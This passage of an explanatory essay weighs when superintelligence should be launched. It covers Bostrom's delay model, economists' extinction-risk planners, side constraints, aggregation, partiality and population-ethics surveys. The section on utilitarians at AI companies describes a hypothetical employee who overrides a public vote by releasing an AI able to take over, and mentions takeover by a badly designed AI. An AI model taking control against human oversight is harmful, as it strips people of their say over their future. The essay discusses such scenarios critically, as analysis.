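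The best length of the pause depends on the ordinary death rate. Suppose people learned that deaths from age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then be about as bad for them as waiting less than ten years is now, and a long delay could make sense. If weaker AI systems made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, a shorter pause would be better.

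Bostrom also models safety tests for a decision-maker who at first thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts the remaining risk by 20%, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk. Ignoring the risk removed before the test, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%.

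With tests like these, the decision-maker no longer has to fix a launch date in advance. Systems that keep passing launch early, usually within a year or two, and systems that keep failing wait longer. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but rarely a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also only help if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Different people want different dates

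No single launch date is best for everyone alive. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years to live should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65%, while someone with sixty years to live should want one only if the risk is below about 13%. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom thinks this favors an earlier launch, because waiting is worst for the old, sick and poor. He also considers the opposing idea that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. This would give more weight to the young, who have the most to lose from a failed launch, and so would favor a later date.

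He rejects the idea, partly because old age now brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence might remove. Even today, many old people highly value staying alive. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis leaves out future generations and digital minds, and it treats the launch date as something one person can choose. In practice, a pause might move AI development to less cautious countries or into secret military programs. Enforcing a pause might require a dangerous concentration of power, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

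He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work. This kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds these disclaimers unsatisfactory. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" defense, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should move quickly, and the modest one is that this would follow if only existing people mattered. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, since policymakers may act on it before Bostrom completes the other half.

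Haggstrom also objects that the model counts how long and how well people live but largely leaves out what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks overriding them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism he can't support. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence.

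Readers who commented on the paper online raised similar objections. Many existing people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and would count extinction as a loss beyond their own deaths. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and thinks its effects roughly cancel out. People who want a later date for their grandchildren's sake may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, but no similar conflict offsets a wish for humanity to survive.

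Even a modest wish to help later generations can greatly lengthen the best wait before launch. In the basic model, the best wait for a system with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about eight months, when the risk is about 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost eleven years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

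Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 96.5% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 49 years per person, more than the 40 they now have left, so the now-or-never rule would favor the launch. Hardly anyone would accept that policy. The problem comes from averaging gains and losses across people, which someone can reject while still believing that only existing people matter.

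Other commenters pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. They also thought Bostrom gave too little weight to the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Both possibilities favor waiting. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the view as correct all things considered, and that it might be one part of a more plausible mixture of views.

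### How much risk economists' planners accept

Economists have modeled a related choice, in which a planner decides whether faster economic growth is worth a risk of extinction. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, found that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

In an example described by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, AI makes people about 50 times richer over 40 years but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. The chance of extinction over the whole period is about one in three (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Jones found that planners with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, would accept this gamble. If extra consumption loses its value fast enough, welfare has an upper limit, and planners are far more cautious. Jones found that they can remain this cautious even if AI causes explosive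 growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare growth of 30% a year under AI control with 1.75% a year without it. Their planner discounts the future, and at their middle rate of 3% a year, the first century carries 95% of the weight of a constant stream of welfare. The planner doesn't exclude future generations, but cares mostly about the next few decades. Welfare at any time is:

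u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of a minimum level at which welfare is zero, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes logarithmic. When θ is greater than 1, welfare cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1).

The middle column below shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner in their model would accept. (For θ = 1.5, their text gives 0.0028%, but their detailed results give 0.28%.) The last column shows the same calculation with a different assumption about how well off people already are.

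| θ | Growiec and Prettner's result | If consumption today is 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

Growiec and Prettner's very low figures depend on the starting level of consumption. Their results match a level about 47,000 times the minimum. With θ = 2, people today would then already have about 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth could add almost nothing. If consumption starts at only 50 times the minimum, the planner accepts a risk of about 1%, which is still cautious but roughly a thousand times higher.

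Growiec and Prettner consider values of θ above 1 more realistic because most estimates of how individuals treat risk fall in that range. They add that the political leaders and chief executives who will probably make the decision may be much less cautious than the average person.

The effect of the discount rate also depends on when extinction would happen. With logarithmic utility, cutting the rate from 3% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 69%, because the planner gives more weight to the wealth that would follow survival. But if extinction is certain to come later, the more patient planner requires a longer delay before it, about 85 years instead of 42.

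These planners mostly weigh the risk to people's lives against gains in wealth, while Bostrom weighs it against gains in lifespan. According to Bostrom, Jones found that a planner will accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. A person who has enough money may gain little from a fiftyfold raise, but could still gain a great deal from another century of good health.

### The case for caution

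Concern for people alive now can also justify a large effort to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year.

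He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. The $100,000 is the value of removing the 1% risk completely, so how much a government should spend depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to defend spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

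Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the money would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is about three times what it costs to save a life with bednets, so a donor who values all living people equally should choose bednets.

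A rich country's government may reach a different answer. The same $1 billion would save about 3,400 lives in expectation among the 340 million people in the United States. American policymakers already value a life at $10 million, which makes those lives worth $34 billion, or 34 times the cost. AI safety would therefore be a very good investment even if the government counted only people living in the United States now.

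Someone who holds this view can support a very large safety budget and still oppose a long delay, because paying for safety research doesn't require anyone to wait for a cure. Whether to delay as well depends largely on how much life superintelligence would add. In Bostrom's basic model, if a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life, waiting to launch a system with a 10% risk makes sense only if the risk is falling by about 20% a year. If it would add only 20 years to their lives, a fall of about 6% a year is enough.

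## The view that duties, relationships and consent limit what the future can demand

Strong longtermists and those who put living people first both judge options by adding up benefits and harms, and disagree mainly about whose to include. Many philosophers think that what we ought to do also depends on people's rights, promises, relationships and consent, so no such sum can settle it. A surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs must not do it, even though five deaths are worse than one.

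Philosophers call a rule of this kind a side constraint. It limits what we may do to others even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Philosophers also speak of prerogatives, which are freedoms to care about our own lives more than an impartial observer would. For example, a violinist need not give up music to earn more for charity. Someone can accept both ideas and still believe that nearly all the value at stake in AI lies in the far future.

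### From "best" to "ought"

Greaves and MacAskill accept that such limits may exist, so they need an argument to get from what is best to what we ought to do. It has two premises:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint stands in the way and any prerogatives are fairly minor, we ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.

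If their axiological thesis is also true, in those decisions we ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future.

They support the first premise with cases in which most people already accept that high stakes can override duties and prerogatives. Kant held that we must not lie even to save a friend's life, and critics commonly object that he ignored how much was at stake. In wartime, people plausibly lose some of their usual prerogatives, such as living with their families and keeping out of danger.

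The second premise is most plausible for donors. Someone who has already decided how much to give away violates nobody's rights by choosing AI safety over bednets, and loses little by it. How much to give away is a harder question, since the far future could absorb everything we own. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to how much we are morally required to sacrifice, rich societies today are nowhere near it.

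Their 2019 paper relied on a simpler idea, that when enough value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*. In 2021 they argued more cautiously, allowing that torture, for example, might be wrong however much good it did.

The cautious version is better suited to donors than to the government deciding when to deploy its AI system. Deploying today carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, and the constraint against killing people without their consent is among the most serious, so the first premise doesn't apply.

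In the original example, this constraint and longtermism both favor waiting, because a government that waits kills nobody. But if other dangers are so great that deploying today gives humanity the best chance of survival, a longtermist who ranks options by that chance would deploy, while someone who accepts the constraint could still refuse to impose the risk.

### Better, but not a duty

Mogensen grants that far-future effects largely determine which option is best. He denies that this gives us a duty to choose it.

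He first challenges the Stakes Principle. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Many people think we ought to rescue him no matter how many viewers are watching. Yet if each viewer's enjoyment has some value, then with enough viewers the outcome is better if we don't interrupt the broadcast.

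One could hold that no amount of enjoyment outweighs Jones's pain. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Relieving many people in slightly milder pain is better than relieving Jones, relieving even more people in still milder pain is better again, and so on down to the annoyed football fans. If each step is an improvement, relieving the fans' annoyance is better than relieving Jones.

Duties aren't transitive in the same way. Suppose a train is about to kill five people. We ought to divert it onto a track where it will kill one woman rather than let it kill the five. We ought to let it kill the five rather than stop it by pushing her into its path, which would injure her terribly but not kill her. But she would be better off injured than dead, so it doesn't follow that we ought to divert the train rather than push her. So even if it would be better to let the match continue, we may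 still have a duty to rescue Jones.

Greaves and MacAskill could save their first premise by saying that Jones's claim to be rescued is itself a serious constraint. But then a patient dying of a treatable disease presumably has a similar claim on a donor who could pay for the treatment, which makes the second premise look much less secure.

Mogensen's main argument comes from the non-identity problem. Hiroko wants a child. If she conceives now, an infection will cause the child to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different, sighted child. Mogensen assumes, as he thinks most people do, that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and he agrees that waiting would be better. But if her only options were a blind child or no child, she would be permitted to have the child, and if her only options were a sighted child or no child, she would be permitted to have none. Anyone who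 says it would be wrong for her to have the blind child instead of the sighted one has to explain why, and Mogensen finds no satisfactory explanation. It can't be just that waiting is better, because having a happy child may also be better than having none, and nobody thinks she has a duty to have one.

Policies for the far future resemble Hiroko's choice because they change who is born. When they raise average welfare, they mostly do so by causing better-off people to be born instead of different, worse-off people. Mogensen thinks a duty to do this is even less plausible than a duty for Hiroko to wait. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so the choice is more like choosing between a child with normal eyesight and a child with exceptional eyesight, and people rarely feel that Hiroko must wait to have a child with exceptional eyesight.

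Far more is at stake in the whole future than in one family. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may do so every time she faces the choice, and may resolve in advance to do so. With enough repetitions, the lost value can be as large as we like. This step is open to doubt, because we can't always turn a permission for one act into a permission for a lifelong policy. Someone may be permitted to ignore one charity appeal, yet act wrongly by resolving to ignore every such appeal for the rest of their life.

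To explain how so much value could create no duty, Mogensen borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's idea that some reasons can justify an act without making it a duty. For example, the chance to save a stranger's life at great risk to your own would justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But you have no duty to take that risk, even if you would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of people we could bring into existence is a reason of this kind. Working for a flourishing far future would then be admirable but optional.

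He adds an exception for lives that are not worth living, which we do have a duty to prevent. In decisions about AI, we would therefore have a duty to prevent a future of lasting misery, but no duty to make a good future better. We would also keep our ordinary duties to the eight billion living people whom an AI catastrophe might kill.

Greaves and MacAskill object that this kind of argument also implies that governments have far less reason to act on climate change than nearly everyone supposes. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any climate policy will change who those people are, so the argument implies that their welfare creates no duties. Mogensen's exception covers only people whom climate change would leave with lives not worth living, and most of the damage will probably fall on people whose lives are worse but still worth living.

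### When small claims do not add up

Jones's case also suggests a more general view of how to compare people's claims. Suppose we can save either one person from a grave harm or many people from a lesser one. On a fully aggregative view, enough lesser harms always outweigh the grave one, while on a non-aggregative view they never do. Limited aggregation is a middle position that lets us add up the lesser harms only if each is serious enough to compare with the grave one. For example, ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but people with headaches can't, however many there are.

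Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that longtermists need full aggregation. In one example, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical care. She can pay for one life-saving treatment now, or set up a foundation that will treat a million minor ailments over several centuries. Limited aggregation favors saving the one life. Heikkinen suggests that preventing extinction may be like setting up the foundation, because being born is plausibly a smaller benefit to a person than escaping extreme poverty. It would then provide a very large number of moderate benefits, while relieving poverty would provide fewer but greater ones.

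Most longtermist projects offer only a chance of success, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two things:

- a treatment for a patient who will otherwise die and who would gain 40 years of life
- a project with a one-in-a-million chance of improving the lives of 100 trillion future people, by as much as 20 extra years would be worth to each of them

If we add everything up, the treatment is worth 40 years and the project is worth two billion. Under limited aggregation, the answer depends on whether we measure claims before or after the uncertainty resolves.

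Beforehand, or ex ante, each future person has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 20 years, which is worth about ten more minutes of life. Ten minutes is too little to weigh against the patient's 40 years, so the patient takes priority however many future people there are.

Judged ex post, by how people actually fare, the answer depends largely on how their chances are linked. If each future person's chance is independent of the others', about 100 million of them will almost certainly gain 20 years each. Losing 20 years is comparable with losing 40, so their combined claims justify the project.

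But if either everyone in the population benefits or no one does, there is a 99.9999% chance that the patient dies and nobody gains anything. One approach is to reduce every claim in line with the chance that anyone will turn out to have it. Each future person's claim then shrinks to ten minutes again, which favors the patient. Another is to add up the comparable claims within each possible outcome and then multiply the total by that outcome's probability, which favors the project.

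If AI is a single turning point, work on AI safety either prevents a catastrophe and benefits everyone who comes later, or makes no difference to any of them. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) concludes that attempts to prevent catastrophes typically give future people only extremely weak claims to our help, whether we measure claims beforehand or afterwards. The claims are weak because any one project has so little chance of helping future people, not because she treats their lives as less valuable. In a separate chapter, she argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a theory that focuses on whether we can justify our actions to the individuals they affect.

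Heikkinen prefers to measure claims beforehand, for a reason he takes from the philosopher Johann Frick. Suppose a million children will die without a vaccine. Vaccine A gives each child a 99% chance of survival. Vaccine B kills 10,000 identified children who have a certain gene and saves the rest. Either way 10,000 children die, so someone who looks only at the final claims has no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other. Yet A seems clearly better, because it gives every child a good chance of survival instead of condemning particular children to certain death.

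### Would ordinary precautions survive?

Many ordinary duties also bring only tiny expected benefits to any one person. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly have changed any other individual's prospects. The same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or cut their carbon emissions. Yet people clearly have a duty to act in at least some of these cases, and they would not if such small benefits never mattered.

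Heikkinen replies that under limited aggregation small benefits matter and are outweighed only by much graver claims. On this view, a citizen should vote unless it means leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that their examples may differ from a choice between the near and far future, since none involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

Mogensen gives a harder case. We can either save one patient who is dying of a disease or vaccinate everyone else against it, saving millions of lives. Each person's chance of catching the disease and dying may be very small, so on a strict ex ante view we should save the patient. Mogensen thinks no one should take that view seriously. This is one reason he believes the non-identity problem, not aggregation, is the real obstacle to a duty to put the far future first.

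Heikkinen agrees that we can't always put the identified patient first. He follows Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that matter, so that large numbers can sometimes prevail. But this concession gives longtermists much of what they need. In another of Heikkinen's examples, Sarah can give $1 million either to about a thousand poor households or to an institute that does fundamental research on AI. To keep giving to the households plausible, Heikkinen has to assume that the AI gift does more good in expectation but not overwhelmingly more. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety does overwhelmingly more expected good than bednets, even on the restricted estimate. This moderate version of limited aggregation is therefore most useful to someone who already thinks those figures are far too high.

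Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against limits on aggregation instead of trying to accommodate them. He doubts that many real projects could offer people in the far future a large benefit with anything like certainty. The best candidates might be projects to prevent futures with extreme suffering, because the claims of people in such futures would be at least as serious as any today. But even these projects would each offer those people only a small chance of help.

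### The case for partiality

Some philosophers begin with the people and things we are attached to. Scheffler (2013), in *Death and the Afterlife*, asks readers to imagine that they will live out their lives normally but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most would be horrified, and that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. If he is right, we already care a great deal about humanity's survival, and we don't need to add up future welfare to explain why. Someone who reasons like this has a strong motive to prevent an AI catastrophe but much less reason to fill the galaxy with people.

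Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, expresses partiality as a formula. The value of an outcome to an agent is:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of each person, animal or AI, and c(i) is its connectedness to the agent, between 0 and 1. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's identity, such as memories, values and shared history, lives on in that being. When many beings share a feature, they divide the credit for it, so private memories count for more than a common language. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same value. Hendrycks offers these illustrative estimates for a typical person:

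| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Stranger from another culture | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Hendrycks argues that connectedness fades from one generation to the next, so we have strong reasons to care about our grandchildren's world and very weak ones to care about people a million years from now. He objects to a remark in Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper that short-run effects act as "little more than tie-breakers." He also applies his view to public office, arguing that a mayor of Chicago who sold the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissfully happy AI might increase total welfare but would betray the people whose city it is.

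The same reasoning may also excuse other kinds of favoritism. Hendrycks denies that his view is tribalism, arguing that shared characteristics such as race provide only negligible reasons for concern. But in his estimates, a stranger from the same culture counts about twelve times as much as one from another culture. An only child has about 17 times the combined weight of all 7.8 billion foreign strangers, and the family dog has nearly 80% of those strangers' combined weight. These weights multiply wellbeing, so the dog matters less if it has less wellbeing to gain or lose. Even so, few people who love their dogs would accept this comparison with billions of people.

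Hendrycks says that we have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone gains from living in a society that condemns cruelty. This reasoning protects people who can take part in that society more than people in the distant future, who can't praise or blame us while we are alive. Hendrycks suggests a very speculative reason to treat future people decently, which is that they might one day use stored records to restore people from the past, and might choose those who had behaved well.

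In his earlier work on prerogatives, Scheffler defends partiality more modestly. A parent may save her own child instead of two strangers without believing that the strangers matter less, because morality leaves her some freedom to act on her attachments. Hendrycks regards this as a mere concession and prefers to make partiality the ideal. But a permission to be partial is easier to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to rank strangers by culture.

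### Utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), a guest commentary, recommends Eigenism and describes utilitarians at AI companies as a threat to humanity. Utilitarians give equal weight to equal wellbeing in humans and in any AI systems that can feel. If such systems could be much happier and more numerous than people, some utilitarians might accept a risk of human extinction for a chance of that future. In the commentary's hypothetical case, the public votes to keep humans in control of AI, but a utilitarian employee who thinks human control would waste most of the future's potential releases a system that can take over.

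There is little evidence that anyone would do this. The commentary cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but the estimate comes from one person, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The commentary also lists ties between senior staff at AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These ties don't show what risks those people would take, and the commentary acknowledges that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

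Defenders of impartiality reply that a utilitarian has strong reason to prevent a takeover by a badly designed AI, which would pursue arbitrary goals and might produce no wellbeing for anyone. A utilitarian may also doubt that AI systems can feel anything, or may expect them to suffer. Defenders add that effective altruists have put unusual effort into preventing human extinction, and that impartial reasoning can reach conclusions that are unwelcome but true, as it did for slave owners.

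These replies show that utilitarians would usually want humans to survive, but not that they would always refuse the gamble. A longtermist who accepts side constraints can say that nobody may risk everyone's life in secret, whatever the expected benefits, while a strict utilitarian can object only that such a gamble would probably turn out badly.

The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that, once AI companies depend less on individual researchers, the US government should block utilitarians' influence within them. Officials would then have to decide which moral beliefs disqualify someone from influence over AI, and people who believe in individual rights have reason to fear that power too.

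### Consent and power

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the most influential approach to existential risk combines the study of extinction with the values of a small, unrepresentative group who favor longtermism and hope for a technologically advanced future. Many people who want to avoid extinction don't share those values. Cremer and Kemp want more democratic control over decisions about such risks. They also warn that attempts to prevent a catastrophe can be dangerous themselves, for instance if governments claim emergency powers.

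Other critics argue that longtermism sacrifices living people to an imagined total. In *Against Longtermism*, Torres (2021) fears that people who believe they are protecting trillions of future lives could justify almost any present harm. In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that longtermists distract attention from the injustices and institutions that cause suffering now.

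Some longtermist writing helps to explain these fears. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described the worst wars and epidemics of the past as "mere ripples" in the great sea of life. Beckstead suggested in his thesis that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries have a greater effect on innovation and growth. Other things are rarely equal, since saving a life costs far less in a poor country. Neither writer recommended harming the people concerned, but in these passages both measure present lives by their effect on the long run, which is what Torres and Crary object to.

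Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their view could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine in the French Revolution if the revolution had good long-term effects. They think not, for two reasons. First, constraints against such serious wrongs may be absolute or nearly so, and at the least, a better expected outcome is not enough to override them. Second, in almost all cases there is another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

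The second reason may fail in the situations that worry the critics. Suppose a government believes that a rival's AI system is about to kill everyone, and that only mass surveillance or a military attack can prevent it. The government would see no gentler alternative, and only the constraint would hold it back. Greaves and MacAskill don't say how much expected good, if any, would override such a constraint. The government might also be wrong about the rival's system, which is a reason to let people outside the government check its claims before it acts.

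A rule based on consent seems simpler but is difficult to apply. If everyone had to agree before the government deployed its AI system, a single objector could block it, and patients could die during the wait without having been asked whether they accepted the delay. Haggstrom's standard, a solid majority of the world's population, is more workable, but it would still let the majority impose a 5% risk of death on people who had voted against deployment. It would also give no vote to future generations, who have the most at stake on the longtermist view.

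Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic control doesn't depend on the majority being right. They can say that a decision that affects everyone should not rest with a few people who have unusual values and face little scrutiny. That argument would apply equally to a company that rushed to deploy superintelligence to save people alive today and to one that held it back for the sake of people who might live in a million years.

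## Whether possible people and digital minds add to what is at stake

A company that delayed superintelligence for the sake of people who might live in a million years would be assuming that their existence would be good. If creating a happy life adds no value, the loss from an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is eight billion lives. If each happy life does add value, the loss also includes the 10¹⁴ later lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which makes the catastrophe about 12,500 times worse. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, it is more than 100 trillion times worse.

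Someone who denies that new lives add value can still care about the far future. *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes surviving (avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) from flourishing (how good the future will be if we survive). If humanity survives, billions of people will be born whatever else anyone decides about AI, and a policy that improves their lives has some value even if creating them doesn't. But the policy will also change which people are born, so a person-affecting theorist can count the benefit only if they care how well future people live, whoever those people turn out to be.

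### Four theories and four small worlds

Suppose we score how well each person's life goes, and a life scored above 0 is worth living. On the total view, we add up the scores. On the average view, we divide that total by the number of people. On a critical-level view, we subtract a fixed level, here 3, from each score before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its score is above 3. On a simple person-affecting view, we compare two worlds only by how they affect people who exist in both.

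| World | Total | Average | Critical level of 3 | Person-affecting, compared with Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 70 | |
| Mixed: the same 10 at 10, plus 10 others at 2 | 120 | 6 | 60 | Equally good |
| Equal: the same 20 people, all at 7 | 140 | 7 | 80 | Worse |
| Crowded: those 20 and 620 others, all at 1 | 640 | 1 | −1,280 | Worse |

On the total view, Crowded is the best of the four, which is a small-scale version of the repugnant conclusion. Parfit showed that we can also reach this conclusion without adding up welfare. Suppose we start with Small and add ten people whose lives are modest but worth living. This harms nobody, so Mixed seems at least as good as Small. If we then bring all twenty people to 7, the newcomers gain more than the original ten lose, and everyone has an equal share, so Equal seems better than Mixed. It follows that Equal is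 better than Small. If we keep doubling the population this way, with everyone ending up equal at a lower level each time, we can get from Small to Crowded in six rounds.

To avoid the conclusion, supporters of the average and critical-level views object to adding the ten people, since Mixed scores lower than Small on both. But both views have trouble with people whose lives are bad. Suppose we must add those ten people at 2 or one person in misery at −5. Adding the ten lowers the critical-level score by 10, while adding the miserable person lowers it by only 8. The average falls to 6 in the first case and to about 8.6 in the second. On both views, then, it is better to add the miserable person. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, give another example. On the average view, adding an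 eleventh person who is slightly less unhappy would improve a world of ten extremely unhappy people.

These two theories also change how bad extinction would be. On the average view, a billion more centuries add nothing if the people in them are only as happy as people have been so far. On the critical-level view, a long future can be worse than extinction even if everyone in it is glad to be alive, as in Crowded, which scores −1,280 compared with 0 for an empty world.

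### Why neutrality is hard to hold consistently

The person-affecting theorist accepts both of Parfit's steps but ends up with an inconsistent ranking. Mixed is exactly as good as Small, because the original ten people are unaffected. Equal is better than Mixed, at least if we add up the gains and losses of the twenty people who exist in both. Equal should therefore be better than Small, but it is worse, because the original ten fall from 10 to 7 and nobody else exists in both worlds.

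The non-identity problem causes a similar contradiction. Suppose an engineer can switch on one of two digital minds, one with a welfare of 5 and the other 9. If creating either is as good as creating neither, then creating the less happy mind is as good as creating the happier one, which few people would accept.

One way out is to treat worlds with different people in them as impossible to compare, rather than as equally good. This removes the contradictions, but nearly every policy on AI changes who will exist, so the theorist could say very little about which policy is best. Another way out is to let the ranking of two worlds depend on which other worlds are available. Then Equal might be better than Mixed when those are the only options, but not when Small is also possible. Critics find it odd that an option nobody chooses should change how the other two rank.

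Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It fits the common belief that parents have no duty to have a happy child but do have a duty not to have one who will only suffer. But if 10¹⁴ people will live in the future and one in a thousand will have a life not worth living, then under the asymmetry 100 billion bad lives count against humanity's survival, and only the interests of people alive now count in favor of it. Some philosophers have concluded that the asymmetry favors extinction. Others disagree, and in some versions happy lives can offset miserable ones but cannot make a future better than one with no people.

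A moderate position is to value new lives, but less than existing ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this has wider appeal than strict neutrality, which would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Even if a possible life has only 1% of the value of an existing one, the loss of the future would still be 125 times as bad as the loss of everyone alive on the restricted estimate.

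### What people say in surveys

Philosophers who defend neutrality often say that most people believe it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using one of Parfit's thought experiments, which has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. People who care mainly about the deaths should see a greater difference in harm between the first two outcomes, while those who care mainly about the lost future should see a greater one between the last two.

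The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to different versions of the question. The table shows how many of those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst thought that going from 80% to 100% was the bigger loss.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
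| The text points out the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity will have a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently think about the victims first and consider the lost future only when prompted. But the last version doesn't prove that they value extra happy lives, because it also included the loss of all human knowledge and culture, which someone could regret without thinking that more people are better than fewer.

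Caviola and colleagues tested neutrality more directly. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then to rate how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. These ratings are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so there was no sign of the asymmetry. A second experiment with 369 people had the same result, and the effects were stronger when the imagined world was initially empty. In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of people thought a possible child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have the child.

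Other ways of asking produce different answers. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, barely above neutral. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, cites a pilot study in which 172 people imagined creating a new world. They typically wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. The center campaigns against suffering and has chosen evidence that supports its case, but the result suggests that many people become much more cautious when creating happy people also means creating unhappy ones.

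People can also think extinction is bad without being longtermists. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 people in the United States and 143 in China. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese said extinction within a century would be bad. The median estimate of its probability was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, but people thought the probability would have to be 30% or 40% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. A separate group of 251 Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

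In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the same researchers first asked half of the participants how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die before this became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the probability at which people would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. It did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues, so they were probably not multiplying probabilities by stakes.

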